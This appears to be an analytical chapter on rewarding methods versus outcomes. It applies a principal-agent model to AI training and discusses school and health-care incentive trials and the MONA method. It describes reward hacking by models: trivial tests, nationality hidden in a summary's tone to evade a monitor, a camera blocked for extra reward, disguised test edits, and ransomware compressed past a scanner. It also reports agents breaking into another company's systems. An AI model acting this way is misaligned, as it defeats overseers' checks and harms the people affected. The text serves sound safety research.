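When the principal in Prendergast's model pays for effort, she knows nothing about which task is better. Suppose instead that she can score each task before work starts, and that the score has correlation ρ with the task's true value. (This extension is an illustration, not part of Prendergast's paper.) As before, there are two tasks, whose values vary independently around 0 with standard deviation σ, and the agent's private benefit B is negligible.

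She orders the task with the higher score and pays the agent for his effort. The higher of two scores is on average 1/√π standard deviations above the mean. A task's value rises by only ρσ for each standard deviation of its score, so the task she orders is worth ρσ/√π on average. The two parties together get

ρσ/√π + e* − C(e*) − m_e,

where m_e now includes the cost of judging the tasks as well as the cost of observing effort. Under outcome pay, the agent picks the better task himself and they get σ/√π + e* − C(e*) − m_y. Method reward is therefore better when

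(1 − ρ)σ/√π < m_y − m_e.

The left side is the loss from her mistakes about the tasks, and the right side is what she saves by not measuring output. If σ is 10 and the saving is 2, ρ must be above about 0.65. An overseer this accurate would pick the better of two tasks about 72% of the time.

If ρ is 0, the score is pure noise and the condition is the same as Prendergast's original one. If ρ is 1, she always orders the better task, so rewarding the method is better whenever it is cheaper. When σ is 10, each extra 0.1 of correlation is worth 0.56, so she should pay at most that much for a second opinion that raises ρ from 0.6 to 0.7.

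Prendergast derives the same term, ρσ/√π, for a principal who has no score. There ρ is the probability that the agent shares the principal's preferences, so that his favourite task is the more valuable one. Otherwise his favourite is random. An agent with ρ = 0.5 is therefore as useful to her as a score with a correlation of 0.5.

The judge has to be more accurate if the agent has more methods to choose from. The table gives the lowest correlation at which rewarding the method works better, again with a saving of 2.

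| σ | 2 methods | 3 methods | 100 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The last column assumes that an agent working for outcome pay can find the best of 100 methods, either from prior knowledge or by trial and error. An agent who can't do this gains less from the freedom to choose, so rewarding the method can be worthwhile even with a less accurate judge.

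Scores can also go out of date. Prendergast describes a new firm in which nobody yet knows what work the next few months will require. A contract that specifies the method would need constant renegotiation, while one that pays for output could stay as it is.

### Why training can lower the correlation

The value of ρ depends on the solutions as well as the judge, and training changes the solutions. If a designer measures ρ before training and starts rewarding the score because ρ is high enough, ρ may not stay high enough during training.

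Suppose the score is the true value plus an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 5. With σ at 10, ρ is 10/√(10² + 5²), or 0.89. The policy then learns to use confident wording because it raises the score, and uses much more of it in some solutions than in others. If this raises the standard deviation of the error to 15, ρ falls to 10/√(10² + 15²), or 0.55. That is below the threshold of 0.65, although the overseer judges exactly as before. Something similar happened to the weakest judge in Wang's experiments, which came to accept almost every wrong solution from one policy.

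Policies learn to exploit outcome measures too, so m_y can rise during training while ρ falls. The designer needs to know whether the policy will learn to exploit the outcome measure or the method measure first. It will probably exploit the method measure first if a program checks the outcome by comparing a number with a known answer, but it may not if the outcome is a customer's satisfaction score.

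### Paying pupils for books or for test scores

In Prendergast's model, the agent knows which task is best. If the principal instead knows more about the method than the agent, she has a further reason to reward it, because an agent with a poor idea of what works will choose badly even if he wants a good result.

Schools may be in this position. Fryer (2011), in *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement*, reports experiments in 203 schools with roughly 27,000 pupils, about half of them in a control group. Dallas paid second graders $2 for each book they read and passed a short computer quiz on, up to 20 books a semester. New York paid fourth and seventh graders for their scores on ten tests, and Chicago paid ninth graders for their grades in five courses. Fryer assigned whole schools at random and measured the effects on separate tests for which pupils were not paid. The effects below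 are in standard deviations of test scores.

| Pupils | Paid for | Average earnings | Effect on reading | Effect on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, second grade | Books read | $14 | 0.012 | 0.079 |
| New York, fourth grade | Test scores | $139 | −0.026 | 0.062 |
| New York, seventh grade | Test scores | $232 | 0.004 | −0.031 |
| Chicago, ninth grade | Course grades | $696 | −0.006 | −0.010 |

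None of these effects is statistically significant. The experiments could reliably detect only effects of 0.15 or more, and much smaller gains would have justified such small payments. But the payments didn't clearly improve even the results pupils were paid for. By the end of the New York experiment, paid seventh graders scored 0.115 lower than the control group on the maths tests they were paid for. Chicago pupils' grades rose by 0.093, which was only marginally significant.

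The Dallas average combines two groups with different results. Pupils who took the reading test in English gained 0.173, the only clear improvement in the study. Those in bilingual classes, who took a Spanish test, scored 0.118 lower than their control group, though this could be chance. They had read about six books in English and nine in Spanish. Fryer suggests that reading in English may have crowded out the Spanish that the weakest of them were still learning. If so, the payer had chosen a method that worked for the pupils tested in English but was bad for those in bilingual classes.

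Interviews in New York suggest why paying for scores did so little. The pupils liked the scheme, and when one school asked its pupils to propose a new school law, they voted almost unanimously to take paid tests every day. But when researchers asked pupils how they could earn more on the next test, they talked about reading the questions more carefully or checking their answers. None mentioned studying harder, doing homework or asking a teacher for help with a difficult topic.

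In the 2010 working paper of the same title, Fryer concluded that rewards for inputs raise achievement but rewards for output don't. The published version presents this as speculation, because the cities differed in much more than what they paid for. Pupils may also have lacked the self-control to work for a distant reward, needed better teaching to benefit from their effort, or thought test scores too unpredictable to be worth working for.

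Hirshleifer compared the two kinds of reward in one field experiment. Pupils paid for their work on a learning activity scored 0.58 standard deviations above the control group and 0.34 above pupils paid for test performance. Paying for the activity was about twice as cost-effective as paying for test performance. It worked particularly well for pupils who tended to prefer immediate rewards to later ones, which suggests that rewarding the method helps partly because the reward comes sooner. The payer can benefit from this even if the pupils already know how to study.

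### Paying for maternity care

Agents who know more than the payer should do relatively better when they are paid for outcomes. *Different Strokes for Different Folks?* (Mohanan, Donato and colleagues, 2021) tested this with maternity-care providers in India. One type of contract paid providers for the inputs they used in caring for patients, and the other paid them for patients' health. The researchers observed and verified both the inputs and the patients' health.

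J-PAL, a research network that runs and summarises such trials, reports that each contract reduced heavy bleeding after birth by 20–23%, but payments under the output contracts were four times as large. These payments wouldn't count as a loss in Prendergast's model, because they are only transfers. A health ministry with a fixed budget, though, would get about the same benefit for a quarter of the money by paying for inputs.

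Under the input contracts, patients' health improved regardless of the provider's skill. Under the output contracts, J-PAL reports, more skilled providers did better and tried new ways of delivering care. This is what the condition predicts if skilled providers know good methods that the contract leaves out. Mohanan and colleagues are more cautious and say only that providers with advanced qualifications may have performed better under output contracts.

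*The Theory of Value‐Based Payment Incentives and Their Application to Health Care* argues that payers should generally give more weight to evidence-based measures of process than to outcomes. The argument is mainly conceptual, and the paper describes its choice of evidence as selective. The argument also depends on the measures being evidence-based. Researchers have already measured how these treatments affect patients, so a payer can reward a treatment without measuring its effect again each time. A designer who rewards an AI system for an unfamiliar method has no such studies.

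### Supervising the process for the sake of safety

The experiments with pupils and health workers test which reward gets better results for the money. Some AI researchers favour method reward for a different reason, which would hold even if outcome reward produced better measured results.

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun proposed building AI systems from reasoning steps that people can understand and supervise, instead of training them end to end on results. They worried that a powerful system trained on results would learn to game the way those results were measured. They also pointed out that some of the most important work, such as long-range forecasting, lacks outcomes to train on.

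The condition can include this concern in m_y. Suppose that once in a thousand tasks, outcome reward leads the agent to a method that does 5,000 of damage the measure doesn't register. The damage averages 5 per task, which raises the advantage of method reward from 2 to 7. When σ is 10, the most an overseer can lose by choosing at random between two tasks is 5.64. She should therefore reward the method even if ρ is 0, as long as the methods she approves don't carry the same risk. But the choice depends heavily on how likely and how damaging such failures would be, and nobody has good estimates of either.

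### Approval in place of future rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a training method based on this idea at Google DeepMind. The method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward for unwanted behaviour by taking several steps that work only in combination.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an action according to the reward it earns immediately plus the rewards that follow later in the trajectory. A policy can therefore learn to take a step only because it makes a later reward easier to get. MONA adjusts the action in state s_i to maximise only

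r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval, her estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. She gives it without seeing what the action leads to. The policy can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer checks that the tests are correct but not that they are thorough, so easy and thorough tests both get a reward of 0.9. The program then passes all of the easy tests, for a reward of 1, or 60% of the thorough ones, for a reward of 0.6. Ordinary training favours easy tests because their total reward is 1.9, against 1.5 for thorough tests. MONA adjusts the first step using only that step's reward, which is 0.9 either way, so the model has no reason to switch to easy tests.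 It has no reason to avoid them either, unless the overseer's approval reflects how thorough the tests are.

Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash on simple Python problems. They told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start so that training had something to improve. Another language model scored the tests it wrote for validity and correctness. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on high-quality tests it hadn't seen. Both methods used the same rewards, and the results held across ten training runs of each method.

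In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject the loan. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality.

Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but an English teacher with the same figures as having "very little disposable income". The monitor almost never objected, yet changing only the nationality on an application greatly reduced the accuracy of the model's decisions. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality,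 and changing the nationality made no difference.

The experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows that ordinary training can produce hidden reasoning, but not that the monitor's penalty caused it. In one run, they accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that it rewarded references to nationality. The model still encoded nationality without mentioning it. They think the model probably tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before training.

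The third test was a small simulated grid in which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected this. The agent earned 1 for each box and lost 0.01 at every step, so blocking the camera and pushing in a second box increased its total reward if this took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that took enough future steps into account learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in only one box.

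Farquhar and colleagues also added errors to the approval in the grid, which amounts to lowering ρ. Agents then had to look further ahead to complete the task reliably. Even with large errors, there was a range in which they looked far enough ahead to do this but not far enough to learn to block the camera. A designer could look for such a range in a real task, but she would need some way to recognise the hack to know where the range ends.

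### What the approval may depend on

If the overseer tries to improve her approval by checking what actually happens after each step, she can bring back the behaviour she meant to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by having a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary and using the result as the approval. The model again learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the fixed copy responded to it.

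Assigning credit by replaying the task from a recorded step therefore removes MONA's protection when the final reward is wrong, because steps that exploit the reward also get credit.

Asking better forecasters can cause the same problem. If the overseer based her approval on a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden signal in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward. She would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that she should usually predict for herself how useful an action will be. She only needs to see why the step would help, even if she couldn't finish the task herself.

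### What MONA costs

A policy trained this way won't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. MONA would have struggled to learn that move, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. In Go this would be a pure loss, since the rules define winning exactly. When the reward may be wrong, though, a strategy that nobody understands could be a real improvement or a way of exploiting the reward's errors.

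MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. A chatbot can still flatter a user in one reply, and a policy can still learn to make a bad step look good to the overseer who approves it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, but they don't know how small that would be for a system much more capable than people.

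A model might still scheme even if training no longer rewards long-term scheming. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's warning, in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020), that a model may learn to pursue its own goals within a task even if training looks only one step ahead. They accept that a model could pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

The MONA paper, published in January 2025, advised against using the method on the systems of the time. It recommended increasing monitoring and fixing hacks as they appeared instead, because those systems could do only limited harm. A year and a half later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The paper's experiments used two-step tasks and a toy grid, so they give little indication of how much performance a designer would lose by using MONA on a long task today.

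### Knowing what to forbid

An overseer who can't tell which method is best may still recognise some that she doesn't want. Prendergast shows how she could use this knowledge. Suppose there are three tasks whose values average −1, 0 and 1, and each value is equally likely to fall anywhere within x of its average. The principal knows the averages and the agent knows the actual values. She can pay for effort and either order the task with the highest average or forbid the one with the lowest and let him choose between the other two. She can also pay for output and allow all three tasks, which again costs her 2 more. The table shows what each option yields under Prendergast's formulas, omitting the terms that all three share.

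| x | Order the best-looking task | Forbid the worst-looking task | Pay for output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.86 | −0.27 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.62 | 3.07 |

Forbidding one task is best in the middle row only on the assumption that the agent does the better task when he has no preference. If his favourite is one of the two permitted tasks, he does it whatever it is worth, and the average is only 0.5. The gain comes from the one case in three in which she has forbidden his favourite, leaving him with no preference between the other two. If he then chose at random, the prohibition would yield 0.5 for every x, and ordering the best-looking task would always be better.

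Prohibitions are easier to justify when the designer combines them with outcome reward. Suppose a coding agent has many honest methods, with success rates spread evenly between 40% and 90%, and can also edit the tests so that any program passes. The overseer knows that editing the tests is wrong but can't rank the honest methods. Outcome reward alone favours editing the tests, which always earns a reward of 1. Adding a ban on editing favours the method that succeeds 90% of the time. If she instead rewarded whichever honest steps looked good to her, the agent would succeed about 65% of the time on average.

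She needs much less knowledge for the ban than for step-by-step reward, because she only has to recognise the forbidden step. But a policy may learn to disguise that step. If edited tests earn 0 when a monitor catches them, editing earns a lower average reward than the best honest method only if the monitor catches more than 10% of cases. If it catches 30% of obvious edits but 5% of disguised ones, disguised edits earn 0.95 on average, compared with 0.9 for the best honest method, so training reinforces them.

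Farquhar and colleagues describe how this could happen with an agent that uses a computer to make money. The agent discovers that it can send ransomware, but a scanner detects the malicious code in its messages. If the designer penalises the agent for the scanner's alarms in ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra approval, so the agent would have no reason to learn it.

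The designer can sometimes avoid the problem by making the forbidden step impossible. If the agent has no permission to change the test files, it can't earn anything by disguising an edit. It may still find another way to cheat, such as recognising the tests and returning the expected answers, so she needs to keep checking for methods she didn't think to forbid.

### Choosing what to reward

The table below combines these results. "Reliable" means that the judgement stays accurate enough when the policy trains against it, and that it fits the designer's budget. If both judgements are useful but imperfect, the designer may do best to use both. Prendergast notes that when output becomes easy to distort, monitoring both effort and output can be best if the principal can afford it.

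| | The outcome measure is reliable | The outcome measure is unreliable or comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| **She can reliably judge which methods are better** | Reward whichever is cheaper to judge. Add method reward if the agent doesn't know how to get results, or if the method itself matters, as in a proof. | Reward the method, as MONA does, and keep later outcomes out of the reward for earlier steps. |
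| **She can recognise only forbidden steps** | Reward the outcome, and block forbidden steps or penalise them. | Block forbidden steps, but don't treat the remaining steps as good. Divide the task into parts she can judge before training on it. |
| **She can't judge the method at all** | Reward the outcome, and keep the record in case someone can interpret it later. | Neither reward is safe to train on. Find a better judge or a different task. |
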